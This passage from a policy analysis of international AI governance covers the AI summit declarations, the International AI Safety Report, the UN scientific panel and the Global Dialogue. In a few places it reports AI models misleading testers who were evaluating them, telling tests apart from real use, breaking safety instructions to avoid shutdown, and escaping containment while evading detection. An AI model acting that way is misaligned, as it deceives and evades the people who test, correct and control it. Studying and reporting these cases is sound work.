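This answer was better for rich countries than for others. The Council of Europe was about to finish its convention, whose drafters had discrimination and threats to democracy in mind, but only eleven non-member states joined the negotiations, none of them African. Of the nine Bletchley countries outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, only Ukraine had a seat, as a Council member. The rest could point to UNESCO's non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

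The Declaration was broader than critics had feared. The signatories called human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and several other concerns "critically important". A group of academics had worried that talk of human extinction would crowd out everything else, but they conceded in The Conversation that their worries had been "somewhat misplaced". They still found the list muddled, since privacy is a human right and ethics surely includes fairness. They also thought the Declaration's value might be largely symbolic. City A.M. reported that other experts called it "doom mongering" and limited in scope.

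*After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023) gives the most accurate reading, which is that the Declaration recognises the wider harms but leaves them outside its resolutions. On the harms critics raised, such as bias and privacy, the signatories "welcome" the efforts of other forums but set out no programme of work. On frontier AI, they "resolve" to cooperate and give themselves an agenda.

Hawes and Hall were not very worried by this. No other forum seemed about to take up the long-term risks, and they saw no clear sign that work on those risks had held back cooperation on other risks.

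### Severe risk at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders adopted one text and ministers another. The leaders' Seoul Declaration called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not name any severe risk.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement, adopted the next day, was much more specific. It recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight. It made Bletchley's "issues of control" specific enough to test for, giving as examples a model getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without permission.

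The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was only an "ambition", but unlike anything in the Bletchley agenda, it had a date.

Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but were not among the 27 countries whose ministers agreed to the stronger wording. Mexico and New Zealand were among the 27 but had not endorsed the declaration. We do not know whether China would have blocked the stronger wording, though it had accepted the word "catastrophic" in the declaration six months earlier.

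### The refusal in Paris

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds. The only specific risk it names is to "information integrity", and it does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Most of the text is about jobs, energy, sustainability and access to AI.

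The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts differ, partly because the French presidency let almost anyone sign. The list in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries, with Estonia listed twice. They include a university, the AI company Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had signed the critical communiqué at Bletchley.

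Britain and the United States did not sign the statement. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the government's reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The government agreed with much of the statement, but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

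The complaint about security has some basis, because governments did not name cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns at Paris, as they had at Bletchley. The complaint about governance is less convincing. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted as a landmark, was no clearer on that subject, and the Paris signatories at least committed themselves to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel.

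The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Wording about safety would hardly have won it over, since Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety" (RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*). The American administration that had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley had left office three weeks earlier.

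RUSI adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are missing from the Canadian list, although the list does not show whether each government refused or stayed away.

### New Delhi

A year later Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran and Israel. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the number of endorsers rose from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later. The 91 are 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

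*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It uses "voluntary" ten times. At Bletchley, governments had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. At New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The second phrase looks like a remnant of the first. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but the language had moved a long way between the two summits.

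The people who had wanted a broader idea of safety did not get it either. The New Delhi text does not mention human rights, bias, discrimination or privacy. When governments widened the agenda after Seoul, they dropped the extreme risks first, then most of the everyday ones.

The New Delhi text also helps us judge the explanations for the American and British refusals to sign at Paris. It leaves out "inclusive", "diversity" and "human rights", which were all in the Paris statement, and adds a reference to "national sovereignty". These changes fit what CSIS reported about American objections, but they fit the British explanation badly. Britain said it refused to sign at Paris because the text was too weak on national security, yet it signed the New Delhi text, which does not mention national security. Downing Street insisted that its Paris decision was not about the United States, but the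 two countries have taken the same position on every one of these texts.

### Whether more signatures meant weaker content

Here are the texts in order of size:

| Text | Endorsers | Gravest harm named | Mentions loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders, 2024) | 10 countries, EU | None in particular | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries, EU | Severe risks from chemical and biological weapons and from models that evade oversight | Yes |
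| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, EU | "Catastrophic" harm | Yes |
| Paris statement (2025) | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | Damage to information integrity | No |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 89 countries, EU, one UN fund | None | No |

The two largest groups of signatories, in Paris and at Bletchley, produced the two weakest texts on safety, as the trade-off between depth and participation would predict. But the strongest text came from the Seoul ministers, who represented almost as many countries as signed at Bletchley, and not from the smallest group. CSIS leaves the ministers out when it compares 29 signatories at Bletchley with 11 at Seoul and 61 in Paris.

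Other things changed along with the number of signatures. The last two texts came after Donald Trump returned to office, and their hosts had different priorities. France wanted to attract investment, and India put development first, as The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes. Five texts are too few to separate the effects of these changes.

The lists of signatories give some reason to doubt that newcomers diluted the wording. Of the 28 countries that accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the Indian embassy's list for New Delhi. These governments had no objection in principle to naming severe risks, and most of them had done so twice. But one determined objector can be enough to weaken a joint text, and the United States had become a plausible objector.

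The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from nine days before the New Delhi text was adopted, already has the security paragraph in its final wording but lists the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C". So the weak wording was in place before the final list of endorsers existed. Indian officials may have kept it weak to attract signatures, or because they cared more about other subjects. We could tell which only if a host that wanted strong language on safety also invited ninety governments to sign it, and no host has tried that yet.

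## A shared technical assessment

By February 2026 governments had dropped severe risks from their joint declarations, but most of them were still nominating experts to advise on a report about those risks. Sunak had asked for both the report and the first declaration in October 2023.

### From a proposed panel to a single report

The idea was already in the press when he asked. A week earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Suleyman (2023) argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that lawmakers needed a basic understanding of what AI is, how fast it is developing and where the worst risks lie before they rushed into "over-regulating", and that they lacked one. The panel would collect existing evidence and predict how AI would develop, including where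 models might be in three years. It would do no research of its own and propose no policies, which Suleyman and Schmidt thought would keep it cheap and impartial.

The day after Sunak's speech, five more people signed on to the plan, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published it. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for a panel of experts from around the world, with stable funding and no regulatory power. The panel would deal only with safety and security, and would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.

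Suleyman and Amodei ran companies that the panel would have reported on, and a body that only finds facts suits a company that would prefer regulation to come later. But Suleyman and Schmidt also hoped that developers would start reporting to the panel before any law required it.

On 2 November, governments agreed to a smaller project, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which the UK government said all the countries at Bletchley welcomed. Britain's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, and the participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. The agreement did not create a permanent organisation with its own funding or a new body for companies to report to.

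Britain could start the assessment at once, though, because the work needed no treaty and no other country's money. Bengio's team published an interim edition in May 2024, six months after the summit.

Some critics objected even to using the IPCC as a model. In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, called the proposal a bad idea that the summit had revived, and described the climate panel's reports as "supposedly authoritative".

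### How Bengio's team writes the report

The report has been called the *International AI Safety Report* since its first full edition. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a Montreal research centre that Bengio founded, run the secretariat. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes how it was produced.

A team of more than 30 people wrote it under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to a group of senior academics, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by governments and international organisations. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

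Governments have little power over the text. Their nominees give only technical feedback, which the writers can reject, and Bengio has final responsibility. The report recommends no policies, so governments have one less reason to dispute its wording.

No government has to stand by anything in the report. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it or of any individual contributor, including Bengio. So when a newspaper writes that thirty countries "back" the report, this means only that they took part.

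The same disclaimer helps with dissent, since nobody has to agree with every line. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology. The report describes disagreements in the text. The 2026 summary, for instance, notes that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones while others expect lower employment and wages. It doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view, which a minister might want to know.

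### What the editions found

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that many techniques reduce the risks of general-purpose AI, but that none can prove a system safe. It left out legal and political measures, though it called them equally important.

The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. It had 96 contributors and nearly 300 pages, and covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as severe risks. It concluded that what general-purpose AI can do was still hard to estimate reliably. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety, called the main conclusions comprehensive and informative but objected that the proposed remedies were mostly technical. It argued that reliability is not the same as safety. A model can do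 exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm if, for example, a hospital uses it for the wrong job.

Two shorter updates followed that autumn. In October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers had made large gains by training models to work through problems step by step. The best models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level and fix more than 60 per cent of the software problems in a standard test, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. They did much worse on realistic office tasks. In a few laboratory studies, models had also recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers. The November update, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), reviewed ways of managing risk, this time including non-technical ones.

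Bengio's team published the second full edition on 3 February 2026. These are some of its main findings:

- several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons;
- criminals and state-associated attackers were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software;
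- safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use;
- current systems could not yet escape human control for good, but were improving at the skills they would need;
- AI had shown no effect on overall employment, though demand for young workers was falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

This edition was also narrower than the first. After consulting widely, Bengio's team limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier and left bias, privacy and copyright to others. The report thus returned to the subject of the Bletchley summit just as governments were moving away from that subject.

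The list of nominating countries hardly changed. It includes 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries are the original Bletchley group, including China, with Mexico and New Zealand added and the United States missing. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final one. They did not explain why. The American government was leaving the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization at about the same time, so it may have objected to international commitments in general rather than to anything in the report.

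### How the climate panel does it

Suleyman, Schmidt and Sunak all took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as their model, but Bengio's report differs from it at nearly every step.

The climate panel's 195 member governments decide together which reports to commission and approve the outlines. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the AI report, governments nominate advisers but not authors.

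The climate drafts then go through rounds of review. Experts comment first, and governments join them on a later draft. The AI report has a similar stage, although its company reviewers have a more direct stake in the result than most climate reviewers do.

The biggest difference comes at the end, when government delegates approve the climate panel's "Summary for Policymakers" line by line, by consensus. Scientists attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. The delegates accept the long report as a whole, without editing it.

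This gives governments real influence over what politicians read. In 2014 they removed a breakdown of countries' emissions by income from one summary, though it stayed in the underlying report. But a government that has approved a sentence can hardly tell the next climate conference that the science is unsettled, whereas nobody can hold a government to Bengio's findings in this way.

Suleyman and Schmidt admired the climate panel, but they wanted a panel of computer scientists "rather than political appointees or diplomats", without the government approval that makes the climate panel intergovernmental. For AI, they were probably right. If the 2026 edition had needed consensus, American officials could have blocked it or bargained over its wording, as a single objector can with a declaration. Because it didn't, the United States could only leave, and the report was published anyway.

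Line-by-line approval is also slow. The climate panel has completed six full assessments since 1990, about five to eight years apart. Climate scientists can work at that pace because the physics does not change between reports and they have decades of published research. Frontier AI has neither advantage. Trager (2024), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warned that an expert commission on frontier AI would face serious difficulties because scientists had done so little research on advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have reasons to withhold important information. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted companies to report to their proposed panel to solve this problem, but governments did not adopt that part of the plan.

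### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly has since set up its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it established in August 2025. Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, traces the panel to the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted at a UN summit in 2024. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. The UN took almost two years to get from promise to report, compared with six months for Bletchley.

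The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. They include two Americans, two Chinese, and one member each from Russia and Iran. American scientists therefore help write this assessment whatever their government thinks of it. The General Assembly wanted work that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and asked the panel to record disagreements as well as consensus. The members have full control of the text, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that none of them has to endorse every point.

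The report is much broader than Bengio's. It covers health, education, jobs, human rights, children and culture, and deals at length with inequality between countries. By its figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

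The UN panel is at least as blunt about severe risk as Bengio's team. Its members warn that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They cite laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The similarity is not surprising, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on his 2026 report. Both reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the problem that policymakers who wait for proof may act too late. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the two reports together in one note.

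A government should therefore be careful about counting the two reports as independent opinions. If Bengio overestimates some risk, both could contain the same mistake. But the UN panel's other members had to agree to put their names to the text, and most of them had no part in the earlier report. The UN report is also meant for governments that were not at Bletchley. The panel wrote this first report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva five days later.

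| | Climate panel | Bengio's report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | 195 member governments | The British government, with the support of the Bletchley countries | The UN General Assembly |
| What governments can do to the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment through their nominees | Nothing directly |
| Must contributors agree on everything? | No, but governments must agree on the summary | No | No |
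| Time between full reports | About five to eight years | About one year | About one year planned |

### Ten times more capable by the next edition

A yearly report may be too slow for AI, even though it is quick by diplomatic standards. To measure AI progress, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

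A year contains 12 ÷ 3.6, or about 3.3, such periods, and 2 to the power of 3.3 is roughly 10. So if one edition describes models that can do an hour's work, its successor a year later will have to describe models that can do about ten hours' work. The UN panel used older estimates, with doubling times of four to seven months. The effect of the interval looks like this:

| Time between reports | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
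|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The actual delay is longer because the report takes time to write. Bengio's team used research published before December 2025 for the February 2026 edition. If the next edition appears in February 2027, a minister who reads the old one just before then will be using evidence that is 14 months out of date. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about fifteenfold in that time.

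Bengio wrote in his foreword to the October 2025 update that "the field of AI is moving too quickly for a single yearly publication." *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that models that reason step by step were a recent development with uncertain implications in January, and that millions of people used them every day by October. Over roughly the same months, the longest software tasks that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

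The updates cover only the areas that have changed most, so a smaller team can finish them faster. The October update came out less than nine months after the first full report, and the next full report less than four months after that. At the rate METR measured, models' time horizons would slightly more than double in four months, and a careful reader can allow for that much change. The UN panel plans something similar, with briefs on particular themes between its yearly reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists the next of those for May 2027. These schedules would be impossible if governments had to approve each summary line by line.

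But faster publication does not help much if experts disagree about what the numbers mean. METR's trend covers tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

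Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with those OpenAI and Google had reported from AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times the actual ones at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. He also found that OpenAI's actual figure had grown much more slowly since June than the forecasts implied.

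Even Bengio's own reports can confuse a reader here, because they measure AI's coding ability by different standards. The October 2025 update has AI succeeding half the time on tasks of more than two hours, while the February 2026 edition has agents "reliably" completing tasks of about half an hour. The later figure is lower because the standard is stricter.

A minister who saw only METR's headline, or only Naam's, would be misled. Resolving such disputes is slow, but it is a better use of a panel's time than trying to publish the latest score first. National AI safety institutes and groups like METR can supply the scores.

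Events can still overtake an assessment published on any schedule. In February 2026, Bengio's team wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a lasting loss of control. On 23 September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* reported that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and tried to avoid detection. The two statements are consistent, because the people in charge did regain control. But a government that had planned around the February text would have been badly surprised by the summer's events.

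### Whether shared facts lead to action

Sunak argued that countries needed a shared understanding before they could act together. Enough time has now passed to see whether such an understanding leads to joint action.

Governments do use the report. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* page reproduces the main findings to support "informed policymaking". In California, an expert group that Cuéllar helped to lead cited the first edition in its advice to the governor in June 2025. Legislators then cited the group's work in the frontier AI law they passed that September. This is weak evidence of influence, because the law's sponsor had already got a stricter bill through the legislature in 2024, before the first full edition existed, and the governor had vetoed it.

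The summits are a better test of Sunak's theory, because Bengio's team timed its editions for them. The interim report came out days before the Seoul meeting, where ministers adopted the strongest of the summit texts on severe risks, which fits the theory. But the first full edition was ready for Paris and the second for New Delhi, and both summits left severe risks out of their declarations. India's technology minister had even called safety and security "critical priorities" in his foreword to the second edition.

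The declarations got weaker between 2024 and 2026, even though the evidence got stronger. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to stronger declarations, we would expect them to have strengthened as the evidence did.

The usual explanation is that governments disagree about their interests more than about the facts. Two governments can agree that a new model would help attackers break into power grids, and each can conclude that it should get such a model first. Shared facts may even make a race worse by showing everyone how much there is to win. Bengio described something like this to the Security Council. The companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, he said, but say that they are locked in a race and keep making the products more powerful. Similarly, governments that approved the same climate summaries then made very different promises in climate treaties.

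This objection is mostly right about limits on powerful models. It is weaker for coordination problems, such as agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, because a shared assessment of which tests work saves every government time.

Facts can also change how a government sees its interests. A government that expects a dangerous model to hurt only its rivals will want different rules from one that expects to lose control of the model. Bengio's team and the UN panel have given governments reasons to take losing control seriously, though neither can make them act on it.

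Countries without frontier companies probably gain the most. Officials in Kenya or Rwanda cannot test the leading models themselves, and before 2024 they had to rely on what the developers and a few rich governments chose to tell them. Now they have a free assessment that their nominees have commented on. They still have little say over what American and Chinese companies build, but they can use the assessment to check what those companies' governments tell them at the next summit.

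## An agreed series of follow-up meetings

A second summit took place because South Korea and France agreed at Bletchley to host follow-up meetings. South Korea would co-host what the UK government called a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would host a full in-person summit a year after Bletchley. Bengio's report was due before the next summit.

They settled little else. They created no secretariat, the permanent office that prepares meetings and keeps records in most international processes, set no standing agenda, chose no method for finding hosts after France, and arranged no review of whether anyone had kept their promises. *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues, pointed out that the Bletchley Declaration gave two broad goals but little detail on how later summits would work towards them.

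France held its summit fifteen months after Bletchley instead of the planned twelve. Each gap between summits has been longer than the last, with about six and a half months before Seoul, nearly nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow more than twentyfold in sixteen months.

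### The Institute for Government's verdict

Matthew Gill assessed the Bletchley results a week later for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. He listed five results: the testing agreement, Britain's permanent AI Safety Institute, an international advisory panel, Bengio's report, and the further summits. He wrote that two weeks earlier this package would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes", but he also called it relatively limited in focus.

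Gill was right about the further summits. Britain could found an institute by itself, and Sunak had already announced one, but he needed other governments to volunteer as hosts for more summits. Until very late, he could not be sure which important guests would come to the first. Gill was too generous about testing. He wrote that developers had agreed to submit their models, but the statement they joined was heavily qualified. He also judged the package against people's expectations in October, which were low.

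Gill thought British influence over AI might already have peaked, since other countries were taking over so quickly. The lack of rules made this more likely, because Britain had no agreed agenda to hold the next hosts to once it had handed the series on. At the Paris summit, Britain refused to sign the declaration.

### How each host changed the agenda

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford University policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), is the fullest account of how the series works. One of its thirty authors, Henry de Zoete, had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, and organisers of the earlier summits took part in a workshop for the memo. According to the memo, the host picks the subjects and usually the guests, and each summit has largely followed its host's national priorities.

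| Summit | Stated themes | Place of severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Main subject |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Part of the safety theme, with a ministerial plan for risk thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | Public interest AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, global governance of AI | Part of the "trust" track |
| New Delhi, 2026 | The impact of AI, with development first | Absent from the declaration |
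| Geneva, 2027 (planned) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Absent from the published outline, which mentions "safe use" |

Little changed at Seoul, perhaps because Britain was still a co-host. Ministers ended the meeting by promising more work on severe risks, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced.

France changed much more. It invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley, and added "Science Days", a "Cultural Weekend" and dozens of side events around the two official days. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, described these plans when Donald Trump had been elected but had not yet taken office. His return to office therefore cannot explain why France had made safety part of one of the summit's five tracks.

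The Swiss government has chosen two priorities for the Geneva summit, according to BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. It wants to use AI as "a driver for prosperity and progress for all" and to encourage trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Its delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. She will help decide the summit's scientific and strategic direction and bring in senior participants. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can hold preparatory events under the name "Road to Geneva". The government expects to spend about six million francs and says that sponsors will have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

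The Swiss outline does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, and neither did the Swiss minister Albert Rösti when he announced the summit's dates in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries that Switzerland chaired that year, so his list may not be a good guide to the summit. The Swiss government also says its plan is flexible enough to take account of new developments. AI agents escaped containment in 2026, which would give Gianotti a good reason to put loss of control back on the programme.

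### Proposals for a steadier series

Before the Seoul summit, Garfinkel and colleagues at GovAI warned that the series might fade. They argued that international forums often become less productive because participants forget what a forum is for or stop believing it can succeed. Each government decides how senior a person to send, how hard to negotiate beforehand and how much to promise. Governments also watch one another, so if some stop trying, others will too.

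Their remedy was to use the Seoul summit to show participants both the problem and some progress. Bengio's team would present its first findings, governments and companies would report what they had done since Bletchley, and participants would discuss "preparedness gaps", meaning risks nobody was yet ready to manage. They also wanted a long-term plan with yearly updates to Bengio's report, company safety policies that improved from one summit to the next, and a working group on whether the world needed new institutions.

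Some of this happened. The interim report was ready for Seoul, companies made safety promises there, and Bengio's report became annual. But the governments did not adopt a long-term plan, and none of their later declarations set up the working group.

Before the Paris summit, Lucia Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series* that the series needed a clearer purpose. Velasco noted that senior officials and executives were already invited to the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several UN meetings on AI. They could not attend everything, and would skip a summit that offered nothing different. Those who did come could not follow five subjects properly. Promises on many subjects would also accumulate until nobody could track them, and poorer hosts would find it especially hard to build on earlier work.

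She proposed that the series focus mainly on the most advanced AI, give companies and civil society a real part, and tie its agenda to the work of the national AI safety institutes. No other major forum focused on advanced AI, and most of the early summits' successes concerned it. The next hosts did not follow this advice.

Dennis and colleagues set three goals for Paris: secure the future of the series, keep senior American and Chinese officials involved, and check progress on earlier promises. They thought protecting existing promises might matter more than making new ones. The series continued, with India as the next host. The United States sent its vice president, but not to discuss safety. The Paris signatories only "noted" the earlier promises.

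The Oxford memo, which Velasco and her co-authors finished a month before Paris, went furthest into the details. It gave several options for each part of the series and recommended a combination:

| Decision | Main options | Recommendation | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation, competing bids, rotation by region, joint hosts | Bids within a regional rotation, decided two years ahead | Hosts known for 2027 and 2028, but no published rule for choosing them |
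| Who runs it | The host, a small permanent team, an independent secretariat | A small permanent team working with the host's staff | Switzerland is organising its own summit |
| Who takes part | The host's guests, a fixed membership, a core group with guests, all countries | A core group on advanced AI and a wider group on public benefits | No core group in the Geneva outline |
| Who sets the agenda | The host, parallel working groups, three successive hosts, a steering committee | A plan for several years, with a steering committee and three hosts working together | The Swiss government set the Geneva priorities |
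| How often | Every six months, or yearly with other work in between | Yearly, with an interim meeting of ministers and technical experts | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |

Later hosts have therefore adopted little of the design. They do now volunteer earlier, and they have alternated between Europe and Asia, though that pattern may be a coincidence. No host has come from Africa or the Americas.

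Velasco and colleagues knew why governments might resist. Countries usually set up an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then calls the meetings, as with the yearly climate conferences. The AI summits began before any such organisation existed. Hosts could design each summit to suit themselves, which helped to attract presidents and prime ministers but made it hard to keep a consistent purpose. Velasco and colleagues wanted enough structure to preserve the purpose without driving the politicians away.

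The memo's compromise has some problems. Only members of the core group could host, and the sixteen suggested members did not include Switzerland, even though the memo recommended neutral venues. They also did not include any country from Africa or Latin America. A committee would set the agenda on advanced AI, but each host would have the final say over what its summit produced. A host with little interest in severe risk could hold the required discussion and then leave it out of the declaration.

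The four GovAI and Oxford proposals are also less independent than they look. Ben Garfinkel co-wrote three of them and commented on the fourth, Velasco's, and Velasco was also the memo's lead author. Their shared position that the series should concentrate on advanced AI is therefore closer to one group's opinion than to four separate findings.

### The UN Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations created a second series of meetings, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and set many of the rules that Bletchley had left open. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary, and the UN scientific panel presents its annual report. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI.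 Four UN offices and agencies form its joint secretariat, according to the United Nations (2026).

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, delegations from 163 countries attended, almost six times as many as at Bletchley. The roughly 3,000 participants included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

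The NYU Center on International Cooperation had hoped that the Dialogue would work towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", which it proposed in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). The first session produced only a summary by the chairs. They saw governments and other participants moving closer together on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

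- AI could do much for development, but countries need the capacity to use it well and must weigh its risks;
- unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines who benefits;
- developers and governments must respect human rights and protect children throughout the life of an AI system;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that this text carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. Only some delegations, for example, raised its point about human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined the delegations' statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay had called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". Japan's and Türkiye's statements did not mention human rights, nor did the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents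 most developing countries. The article concludes that access to AI, along with the ability to govern it, was the only common theme likely to produce commitments.

In Geneva, the UN panel presented its warning about catastrophic outcomes, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript. But the chairs' four points include neither the baselines nor the verification methods. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first in the consultations before the session, while most other groups put safety first.

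Critics doubted that another forum was needed. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argued that researchers and civil society groups had already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the UN had no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They also regretted the absence of the United States, which had in fact sent someone fairly junior. Tanner and colleagues write that an adviser from the White House science office spoke at the Dialogue.

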